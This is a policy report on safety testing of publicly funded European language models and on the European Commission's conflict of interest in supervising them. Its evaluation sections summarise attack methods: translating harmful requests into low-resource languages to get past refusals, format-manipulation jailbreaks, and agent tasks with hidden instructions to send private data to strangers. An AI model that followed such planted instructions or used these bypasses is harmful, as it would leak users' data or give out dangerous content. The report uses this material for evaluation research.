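The first Apertus evaluation already included some of the Code's steps on a small scale. The team described how people might misuse the model, tested a version without its refusals and decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. But it does not seem to have set in advance what result would stop the release, and it reports no estimates of how likely or severe the harm would be. The Code would require it to do both, and to involve independent evaluators and the AI Office.

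The EuroLLM and TildeOpen teams would have to start safety testing almost from the beginning. Both models are far below the compute threshold, so this is not urgent for them. It is more urgent for the Apertus team, whose next model could exceed the threshold.

### Can openness replace testing?

The best argument for doing little testing is that the models are not very capable. EuroLLM-22B and the first Apertus-70B did barely better than chance on difficult science questions. Such a model is unlikely to be more help than a search engine to someone building a biological weapon, and the manual test of Apertus also suggests this.

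This argument is weaker for manipulation. Public models are strongest at writing and translating smaller European languages, which are skills a foreign propagandist would need. Tilde has worked hard to remove the mistakes that help readers recognise machine-written Latvian. If today's public models add to any of the five risks, it is probably manipulation.

Developers can also argue that full openness lets anyone check their work. Outsiders have already found an error this way, when they discovered test questions in the training data of Germany's Soofi S. Researchers can also search a fully open model's training data for dangerous documents, which they cannot do with a closed model.

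Outsiders are allowed to test open models, but they still need the time and money to do it. Companies such as Liip and Artificialy have tested whether Apertus is useful to their customers, but no national institute is known to have evaluated it for systemic risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams often miss problems, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Openness gives them access but not resources. The report also notes that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attacks and the model's access to tools can all change the result. The absence of reported problems in the first few months after a release is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders also tend to test a model only after it is published, when the developer can no longer recall it.

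Refusals protect ordinary users, though the Apertus team is right that they will not stop a determined attacker. A teenager in distress who writes to a town's chatbot will not retrain the model to remove the refusals. Leaving this protection to whoever deploys the model puts the work on organisations with less expertise, such as town halls. Apertus 1.5 comes without an output filter, so a town would have to find or build its own.

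Basic safety tests would take a developer little extra work. The Apertus team ran HarmBench and three other benchmarks on its own two models and 18 others, and published its evaluation code. The EuroLLM team tested its model on 18 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and translation, and could add a few for safety.

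## Can anyone test these models for safety in all of Europe's languages?

Europe has enough people and money to test a model for safety in all 24 official EU languages, but nobody is known to have done this for a public model. By a rough estimate, preparing the questions would take one person just over a year and a half, and checking a sample of one model's answers would take about two months. The harder problems are finding suitable speakers of every language and grading the answers reliably. Testers usually leave most of the grading to another language model. In the Japanese part of an international test, the grading model passed more than half of the answers that human reviewers had rejected.

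### Why a refusal may not carry over

A model can learn some Estonian from its training text, but if most of the refusals in its fine-tuning data are in English, it may answer a question in Estonian that it would refuse in English. The risk is probably greatest in languages that the model writes well enough to be useful but in which it has had little safety training. If it writes a language badly, its answers may be too garbled to help anyone.

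Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that safety work focuses almost exclusively on English, and that translating a harmful request can be enough to get around a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Apertus on data in 149 languages, but acknowledge that their safety tests do not cover all of them.

The amount of safety data in each language is hard to find out, but the amount of ordinary text gives some idea of the imbalance. Before repeating any texts, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English for TildeOpen, 9.8 billion of Latvian, 0.5 billion of Maltese and 0.3 billion of Irish. They estimate that nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing models represent only partially or poorly. Safety data, such as examples of dangerous requests and good refusals, must be far scarcer than ordinary text.

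### What a translated question misses

Developers can translate English safety questions by machine, but a translated question may not test the same thing. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, so an American test of illegal requests may omit it. A test may also include requests that are legal elsewhere. In the international test, Canadian reviewers found that a question about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence because the copyright had expired in Canada.

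Insults and stereotypes are even harder to translate. A literal translation of an English slur may be harmless, while a local slur may have no English equivalent. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reports that a Singaporean authority brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for such problems. They got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

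Models also refuse differently depending on the language. In English, a model often begins a refusal with "I cannot". In Farsi, the models in the international test tended to explain first and refuse later, or to offer a legal alternative without refusing at all. The automatic grader missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer.

### From the first studies to newer benchmarks

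Researchers noticed the language gap soon after chatbots became popular. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a safety benchmark in ten languages, and found that widely used models gave more unsafe answers outside English. Changing the prompt reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers in other languages by 42 percent. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers attacked GPT-4 with harmful requests translated into 12 languages. Languages with little training text were promising routes for an attack. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

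A small test from September 2026, reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, suggests that the gap has not closed. Researchers put 75 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The grader found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3 percent).

The English result looks too good, because in the Apertus team's tests the same model complied with about 19 percent of the plain English requests in HarmBench, the benchmark from which the 75 requests came. The two teams used different selections of requests, which may explain part of the difference. The 2026 researchers also relied on machine translation and on a small version of Llama Guard 3, a grader made by Meta. Meta lists eight languages that Llama Guard 3 supports, and they include only two of the six in this test, English and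 Hindi. The gap between languages may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) is more relevant to Europe. It introduced M-ALERT, a benchmark in five large European languages, and found considerable differences in safety between them. It tested 40 models and examined ten of them closely. It also used Llama Guard 3 as the grader, but in languages that Llama Guard 3 supports. PolyGuard (2025) detects harmful requests and answers, and has its own test data in 17 languages.

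The table also includes the two multilingual tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes.

| Test | Languages | Official EU languages covered |
|---|---|---|
| M-ALERT (2024) | 5 | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish |
| PolyGuard (2025) | 17 | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| LinguaSafe (2025) | 12 | Czech, English, Hungarian |
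| The network's chatbot test (2025) | 10 | English, French |
| The network's agent test (2025) | 9 | English, French |
| *A Translational Note* (2026) | 6 | English |

Together these tests cover 11 of the 24 official EU languages. They leave out Bulgarian, Croatian, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak and Slovenian. Other benchmarks may cover some of these, but the omitted languages include many that public developers most want to serve.

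### What the Apertus team found

The Apertus team's LinguaSafe results differ only slightly across the three EU languages. On questions about crime, where lower scores are better, the large model scored 39.1 in English, 39.8 in Czech and 40.3 in Hungarian. The small model did somewhat worse outside English, scoring 42.5 in English, 45.5 in Czech and 47.3 in Hungarian. On fairness, the large model did slightly better in Czech and Hungarian than in English. Similar scores across languages don't show that a model is safe, because it could be equally unsafe in all of them.

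The team also found faults in the tools. One kind of LinguaSafe question lists five prompts and asks the model which are unsafe. The model must reply with letters only, and any other format counts as an error even if its judgements are correct. After the team rewrote the instructions, formatting errors fell to 0.2 percent for the large model and 0.01 percent for the small one. A weaker model in a smaller language might fail such a test because it misunderstands the instructions. The question also tests whether a model can recognise an unsafe prompt, which is a different skill from refusing to answer it.

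The second fault was in OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for violence on a scale from 0 to 1. The team gave it a request to translate a short Portuguese dialogue that contained a threat to beat someone up. The tool did not flag the Portuguese text, but the violence score rose by 0.90 when the threat was in English.

Because of this error, a town that used the tool as a filter could miss threats in Portuguese. A tester who compared the scores before and after translation might also conclude that the model had added the violence, when it had only translated faithfully. Public models could easily be wrongly marked down in this way, since translation is what they do best. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give only one example, which shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

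### The network's test in ten languages

The largest joint test by governments took place in the months before February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Japan, France, Britain and other countries tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The languages were English, French, Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

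The full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and had a third model grade the answers. People at the participating institutes then reviewed the answers in their own languages and recorded where they disagreed with the grader.

Reviewers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's to be acceptable. Scores in other languages were mostly slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, especially in languages other than English. On privacy, they scored worse in English than in some other languages, so testers cannot assume that a model is always safest in English.

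Overall, French and English scores were only about one percentage point apart, but the gaps were larger on some tests. Both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on private information, and 8 to 10 points higher in English on resisting jailbreaks. In French, they withstood more than 90 percent of attacks that disguised forbidden words, but only about 20 percent of attacks that manipulated the format of the answer.

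The test had several weaknesses. Most languages had few reviewers, and the main results came from a single run. The models also did not always answer in the language of the question. One answered 35 percent of the Farsi prompts in English, so part of its Farsi score reflects its behaviour in English.

### How far can testers trust the grader?

In six of the ten languages, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, and Telugu, at 15 percent. In French it was 8.3 percent, but much of this seems to be about whether an answer counted as a refusal. The French team reports that the grader and reviewers agreed 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

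Even 97 percent agreement can mislead, because most answers are harmless and so easy to grade. The Japanese team's figures for 400 prompts per model show what matters more than the agreement rate.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, passed by the grader | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the grader rejected | 0 | 0 |

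For the second model, the grader was wrong about whether an answer was acceptable in fewer than 5 percent of cases, but it missed nearly two thirds of the unacceptable answers. A developer who relied on it would have reported 11 unacceptable answers instead of 30. In this test at least, all of the grader's errors made the models look safer than they were.

Typically, the model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the grader accepted the warning. The grader also made more basic mistakes. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The grader marked this as a success.

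Human reviewers can also make mistakes. A French reviewer rejected an answer about disabling copyright protection because it gave usable instructions, while an English reviewer accepted a very similar one as too vague. The Japanese team also points out that reviewers could see the grader's verdict, which may have influenced them. If so, the true rate of disagreement would be higher than reported.

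### AI agents are harder still

In the network's next test, in July 2025, the models had to act instead of just answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for English and eight other languages, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks asked an agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless in themselves, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

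Depending on the language, one model behaved safely in about 33 to 57 percent of tasks and the other in 14 to 35 percent. Overall, behavior was slightly safer in English, but only because of the first model. Some failures were unrelated to safety. In English, for example, agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

Two models graded the agents this time. One disagreed with the reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The reviewers' main worksheet no longer showed the graders' verdicts, which may explain part of the increase in disagreement since the chatbot test. An agent's actions are also harder to judge than a single answer.

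Translation was also harder, because a task has to match the software tools it uses. If translators change a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to its behaviour. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points between languages is only about three tasks.

The French team contributed tasks and ran its own version of the test on another model. It also tried a simpler instruction for the grader, removing the need to identify the kind of risk in each task, which the testers already knew. Better instructions like this could improve grading with almost no extra effort.

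### What would 24 languages cost?

Suppose testers write 300 prompts for each of the five systemic risks. That makes 1,500 prompts per language and 36,000 answers per model across 24 languages. A grader marks all the answers, and people check a tenth of them. If adapting a prompt or checking an answer takes five minutes, which is only a guess, the work would take the following hours.

| Task | Items | Hours |
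|---|---|---|
| Adapting the English prompts to 23 languages, once | 34,500 | 2,875 |
| Checking a tenth of one model's answers | 3,600 | 300 |
| Checking all of one model's answers | 36,000 | 3,000 |

Preparing the test and checking the first model would take 3,175 hours, or 1.8 years of work for one person at 40 hours a week and 44 weeks a year. If 24 of the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit can run tests, this would take about 8 percent of their working time for a year. Each further model would take less than 1 percent.

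The unit's main problem is that it rarely needs any one language. A Maltese speaker would take about three and a half weeks to adapt the prompts and check the sample, and only a day and a half for each further model. That is too little work to justify hiring a permanent tester, and 24 testers chosen for their knowledge of computer security or biology are unlikely to speak all 24 languages between them.

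A tenth may also be too small a sample, because it leaves only 30 checked answers per risk in each language. If 10 percent of the answers were harmful, reviewers would see about three of them, too few to show whether the grader had missed half. Checking every answer would solve this, but for 11 models a year it would take 33,000 hours, more than three quarters of the 24 testers' time.

Testers could save effort by choosing which languages to use for each risk. They can test knowledge of weapons mostly in English, but manipulation and discrimination depend much more on the language and the country. If testers covered these two risks in all 24 languages and the other three risks in three languages each, the number of answers would fall from 36,000 to 17,100. They would still need to try some dangerous requests in every language to check the refusals that protect ordinary users.

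### Who has the speakers?

The Commission's translation department is an obvious place to start, since its translators work in all 24 official languages. It has already organised the human translation of general-knowledge questions for EU MMLU. But translators would need help from local experts to replace an American example with one that fits Slovakia or Finland.

The model consortia also have many of the people needed for this testing. OpenEuroLLM includes 20 organisations, BSC has adapted a bias test to Spanish stereotypes, and Tilde has had human reviewers count language errors. University institutes that maintain dictionaries and text collections could do similar work for languages without a large model project.

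Although national authorities know less about language models, they know more about local harm. Data protection authorities, for example, receive complaints from the public. Under the Digital Services Act, member states also appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations with experience in finding illegal content online. These flaggers could suggest realistic examples of hate speech or fraud that would be missing from a translated English benchmark.

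Somebody also has to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in the network's joint tests. In the multilingual one, France reviewed and analysed the French answers, but there is no record that it ran the models. There is also no record that the AI Office ran them, though the evidence on its role is thin. Both ran tests in the later exercise on agents. Adan and colleagues argue that supplying language skills does not enable an institute to evaluate models independently if others control the models, the scoring and the computers.

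Europe could largely avoid this dependence for open models, because a university or authority can run them on its own computers and Singapore has published the prompts and the testing software. Translating the same 699 prompts into the 22 official EU languages that the network left out would take about 1,280 hours, at five minutes per prompt. This would give Europe a first comparison across all 24 languages, though translated questions have known faults.

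### When the builders write the tests

In a small language community, the people who can write a good safety test may also build the model. They know its weaknesses and might unintentionally write questions that avoid them. Their questions could also end up in the training data by accident, as happened with Soofi S. But excluding these people altogether would be a mistake, because there may be few other specialists in Maltese or Latvian.

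A better solution would be to divide the work. A consortium's linguists could help adapt the questions, while an authority chose the final set and kept part of it secret. An institute in another country could run the model, and paid native speakers with no link to the developer could review the answers. This would take more time than letting a developer test its own model, but the extra hours would be few compared with those already needed for translation.

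The choice of grader raises a similar problem. M-ALERT, the small test from 2026 and the Apertus team's toxicity test all used Llama Guard 3, so all three judged models from Meta with a grader made by Meta. There is no evidence that Llama Guard favours Meta's models, but a mistake in it would affect all three sets of results. Llama Guard 3 also supports only six of the 24 official EU languages. Before using any grader in the other 18, testers should compare it with human reviewers in each language and publish how many harmful answers it missed.

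## Can the Commission supervise models that it pays for?

The law allows the Commission to supervise models that it pays for, and there is no known evidence that the AI Office has treated a public model leniently. But the Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and favouritism would mostly mean failing to act, which outsiders can rarely detect. The existing safeguards protect developers from unfair decisions better than they protect the public when the Office fails to act. Setting up an independent agency would probably take until the early 2030s, so attaching conditions to public money looks like a quicker remedy.

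### The Commission's part in OpenEuroLLM

Before the OpenEuroLLM consortium won its grant, the Commission had helped to decide what kind of model it would later supervise. In February 2024 it announced a €25 million competition for one open-source model covering all official EU languages. *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (European Commission, 2024) required the winner to release the model's parameters, algorithms and anonymised training data, and to test the model "in compliance with the future AI Act".

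OpenEuroLLM received €20.65 million, about 55 percent of its budget, from the Digital Europe Programme. The Commission runs part of that programme itself and leaves part to HaDEA, its executive agency for health and digital programmes. Because the Commission supervises HaDEA, the Commission is the funder whichever of them handles this grant. In its slides, the project's coordinator also credits the Czech education ministry and other national agencies.

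In February 2025 the Commission gave OpenEuroLLM its STEP Seal, a mark of excellence that helps projects get more EU money and attract investors (AIwire, 2025). It was the first Digital Europe project to receive the seal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission awards STEP label to multilingual artificial intelligence project for Europe* (2025). On its web page about the project, the Commission promises "compliance with the AI Act". Nobody could have checked this claim, because the page describes models still to be built. If the AI Office later found a breach, it would have to contradict the Commission's own publicity.

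The consortium also needs supercomputer time from EuroHPC, and the Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board. At an illustrative €2 an hour, the grant of 10 million GPU-hours would be worth €20 million, about as much as the cash funding. OpenEuroLLM describes itself as the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC centres. It says it needs more computing time for its final models, so it will probably have to ask EuroHPC again.

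### Where the supervisors work

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the AI Office within DG CONNECT and subjects it to that department's annual management plan. The Office must investigate infringements and evaluate models, but it must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. Its operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, so the Commission pays for safety tests and OpenEuroLLM from the same programme.

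Two of the Office's six units, "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", are under the same director as "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance". The overlap was even closer until December 2025, because the director also led the safety unit. The Office also coordinates the network of AI factories, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is politically responsible for both funding and supervising the models. In June 2026 she welcomed EUROPA's victory in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge as proof that Europe "can lead in advanced AI on its own terms", and in August she spoke about the start of enforcement. If the Office ever wanted to fine EUROPA's makers, it would need her support.

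The AI Act does not require this arrangement. Article 88 entrusts enforcement to the AI Office but leaves the Commission its "powers of organisation" (ai-act-law.eu), and the Commission set up the Office by its own decision. So it could probably move the two supervisory units to another department without asking Parliament or the member states.

### What the law demands of the supervisor

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". No similar requirement applies to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 64* has only two sentences about the Office, which require the Commission to develop expertise through it and member states to help. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, also requires "complete independence" of national regulators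 but not of the Commission.

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) goes further and says that no equivalent requirement of independence applies at EU level. This is slightly overstated, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to impartial treatment by its institutions, the treaties call for an independent administration, and staff rules keep officials away from files in which they have a personal interest. But these rules mainly address personal bias and outside pressure. An official with no ties to OpenEuroLLM could obey all of them and still work for a director who wants the project to succeed.

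The legislators foresaw a related conflict, so the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, supervises EU institutions that fall under the Act. This rule does not help with OpenEuroLLM, because the partners are mostly universities, research centres and companies.

### How favouritism might look

An enquiry could start late or take too long. Articles 91 and 92 set the Commission no deadline, so outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from a shortage of staff. Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission postponed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine on Google in early 2026. These cases suggest that politics can affect timing, but they concern trade pressure on behalf of foreign companies. No comparable delay for a publicly funded model is known.

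The Office could also interpret unclear rules in favour of public projects, such as those on who is the provider of a consortium's model and when research stops being exempt. The closest thing to evidence of this is the higher compute threshold in the 2025 guidelines, which spared small university models. But the Commission gave a reason for the change, and companies benefit from it too. No public developer is known to have received questions in August, but this is weak evidence because the list of recipients is unpublished.

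Designation would be a harder test. If EUROPA's model stays below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission will have to decide whether it still poses systemic risk. By designating it, the Commission would tell the public that a prize-winning European model could cause large-scale harm. But the Commission has already promised frontier performance, which is close to the legal reason for designating a model, so it would find it awkward to argue later that the model was ordinary. The question has not come up yet because the model does not exist.

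Finally, the safety unit could use its scarce testing time on competitors of the projects the Commission funds. Its known cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, but those companies' recent incidents and far more capable models are enough to justify that focus. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warns that the Commission might punish foreign companies too harshly to make Europe less dependent on them. An American developer could raise that suspicion even if the Office treated every public model correctly.

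The Commission's incentive to be lenient may be stronger for national models than for OpenEuroLLM. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission tends to spare national champions when it needs their governments' support for a law or the budget. Poland's digital ministry is the provider of PLLuM, and fining it would be awkward for the Commission while it is seeking Poland's agreement to the EU budget for 2028 onwards.

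In March 2026 Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws incorrectly, though the rules on general-purpose models were not yet enforceable. It added that such evidence is scarce because usually only the Commission and the company know enough to judge whether there should have been an investigation. Bruegel also cited a 2019 study of American banks, which found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobbied them. A regulator that has chosen and paid for a project might be at least as reluctant to act against it, but the study did not test that.

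### What the safeguards can catch

Grant conditions give the Commission leverage. It can withhold or recover money when a project breaks its grant agreement, and OpenEuroLLM's €20.65 million grant is larger than the AI Act's basic maximum fine of €15 million. But a promise to comply with the Act adds little for a model below the systemic-risk threshold, because the Act does not require safety tests for such models. To withhold or recover money, the Commission would also have to admit that a project it had chosen was failing.

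Separate units help limit casual influence, since the people who write the grant calls are not the people who test models. But the 2024 decision creates no separate reporting line for the supervisors and no rule for cases where the Office supervises a project the Commission has funded.

The scientific panel also relies on the Commission, although it looks more independent. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 of 7 March 2025*, the Commission selects the experts for renewable two-year terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat.

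The panel can prepare an alert about a model on its own initiative, but needs a simple majority to send it, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. To request information from the developer first, the expert in charge needs the support of a third of the members, and the Office can still refuse. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they are not paid for work on an alert that the Office did not request.

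The experts must not work for a provider of AI models, and they must publish their interests. The first rule is harder to apply to a consortium. If Charles University is OpenEuroLLM's provider, an expert employed by another partner might not count as working for the provider. A declaration of interest should reveal the connection, but the Commission would have to decide what to do about it. The regulation also allows the secretariat to withhold a panel opinion that would disclose "strategic interests of the Union". A reluctant Commission might try to apply this to an unfavourable opinion on a flagship European model.

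Four safeguards involve people outside the AI Office and its panel.

| Safeguard | Who can use it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89 | Firms that build on the model | The Commission learns of a suspected breach and decides whether to act |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens and residents, or the Ombudsman on her own initiative | An inquiry into delay or a conflict of interest, with non-binding recommendations |
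| European Court of Auditors | The auditors themselves | A report on how the Commission spent money or ran the Office, often years later |
| Court of Justice | Mainly the provider; member states and EU institutions can also sue over a failure to act | A binding judgment that cancels a decision or finds that the Commission unlawfully failed to take one |

Only the Court of Justice can bind the Commission, and it mostly hears from developers that object to a penalty. A developer that benefits from leniency has no reason to sue. A competitor could not easily force an investigation, because the Act lets the Commission decide whether to open one. A fined competitor would also be unlikely to succeed by citing lenient treatment of EUROPA, since EU courts do not excuse one party from a rule because another was unlawfully excused.

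Complaints from downstream firms are also unlikely to reveal much. A small company whose product depends on a free public model has more to lose than to gain from a case against the model's developer. The Ombudsman may be the most useful of the four when somebody suspects favouritism, because her office can inspect the Commission's files.

### How the European Central Bank separates its tasks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has managed a similar conflict since 2014, when it began to supervise the euro area's largest banks. It also sets interest rates. An official responsible for both might keep rates low to keep a weak bank from failing, or overlook a bank's losses to avoid disturbing the markets.

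EU law therefore requires separate staff and reporting lines. A Supervisory Board drafts decisions about banks and sends them to the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. A draft takes effect unless the Council objects within a fixed time. The Council must discuss supervision separately from monetary policy. The separation is incomplete, since the people who set interest rates can still block a decision about a bank. But they have to object formally, and national supervisors can then ask a mediation panel to handle the disagreement.

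The Commission could copy much of this internally. A small board with no members from the innovation units could draft decisions on models the Commission has funded, and the commissioner could be required to publish reasons for rejecting a draft. That would make inaction easier to see, but enquiries that never led to a draft would remain hidden unless the board also reported how many it had opened and closed.

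The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is fully separate from the Commission. Its executive board decides on penalties, and it collects fees from the financial firms it supervises. Research on such bodies is fairly encouraging. According to Bruegel, a study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that formally independent ones had better reputations for enforcement. Another study found that the benefit disappeared when governments kept control in practice.

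### The Commission's case for keeping everything together

*Recital 162* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies central supervision by citing "centralised Union expertise and synergies". Few people in Europe can evaluate an advanced model, and the Commission had trouble filling even one safety unit. People who follow European projects closely may also notice problems sooner. Enforcement experience can also improve new laws, and Bruegel accepts that a separate agency might lose influence over them.

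National authorities are not an obvious alternative. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points for the Act. Several governments also fund or own the models they would supervise, so they have the same conflict of interest as the Commission.

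Zenner and Koomen reply that working in the same institution has not produced much coordination. They report that the AI Office and the Commission's teams for platforms and digital markets have struggled to work together on deepfakes. This weakens the argument about synergies between departments but does not answer the argument about scarce experts, who would be just as scarce in an agency.

### An agency, outside evaluators or conditions on the money

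Zenner and Koomen want the EU to turn HaDEA into a Digital Enforcement Agency under the budget that starts in 2028. Its board would decide on infringements and fines, and HaDEA's grant programmes would move elsewhere. About 140 of the agency's 450 to 500 staff would work on general-purpose models and data rules. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) notes that Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who has long called for more enforcement staff.

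Under the plan, the Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. This is an important gap for public models, because for EUROPA that decision is the one most open to favouritism. The plan leaves it with the Commission partly to satisfy the Meroni doctrine, a line of court rulings since 1958 that limits how much discretion EU agencies may have.

The think tank Bruegel has become more cautious about an independent digital regulator. In September 2025, Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Six months later, Bruegel recommended an agency only for the law on online platforms. It left out the AI rules because it considered them too unsettled and did not want the Commission to lose its experts while the rules were still changing.

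An agency would also take years to set up. *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the Commission to report on the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and on whether an agency is needed by August 2029, and it will be judging its own work in both reports. AMLA needs about four years from its legal creation to full operation, so an agency created in 2028 would be fully operational in about 2032.

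Outside evaluators could start much sooner. Article 92 already lets the Commission appoint independent experts, and the Commission could promise to do so whenever it evaluates a model that it has funded. Somebody else should choose the experts, because the Commission would have the same conflict of interest in choosing them. The promise would not cover models that the Office never decides to evaluate.

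Making evaluation a condition of the grant would solve that problem, even for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Two percent of OpenEuroLLM's budget, about €750,000, could pay for serious testing in one or two risk areas. The developer should not choose the evaluator, and the results should be public, apart from dangerous details. The Commission should pay the last instalment only after the tests are done, whatever the score, so that nobody has a financial reason to hide a bad result.

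Such a condition would create paperwork for small projects, so the Commission might limit it to large models or to those meant for public services. It would also not cover models that national governments fund entirely, unless EuroHPC attached the same condition to computing time. Neither step seems to require a change to the AI Act. It is probably too late to add the condition to OpenEuroLLM's existing grant, but EuroHPC could still set it when the consortium asks for more time to train its final models.
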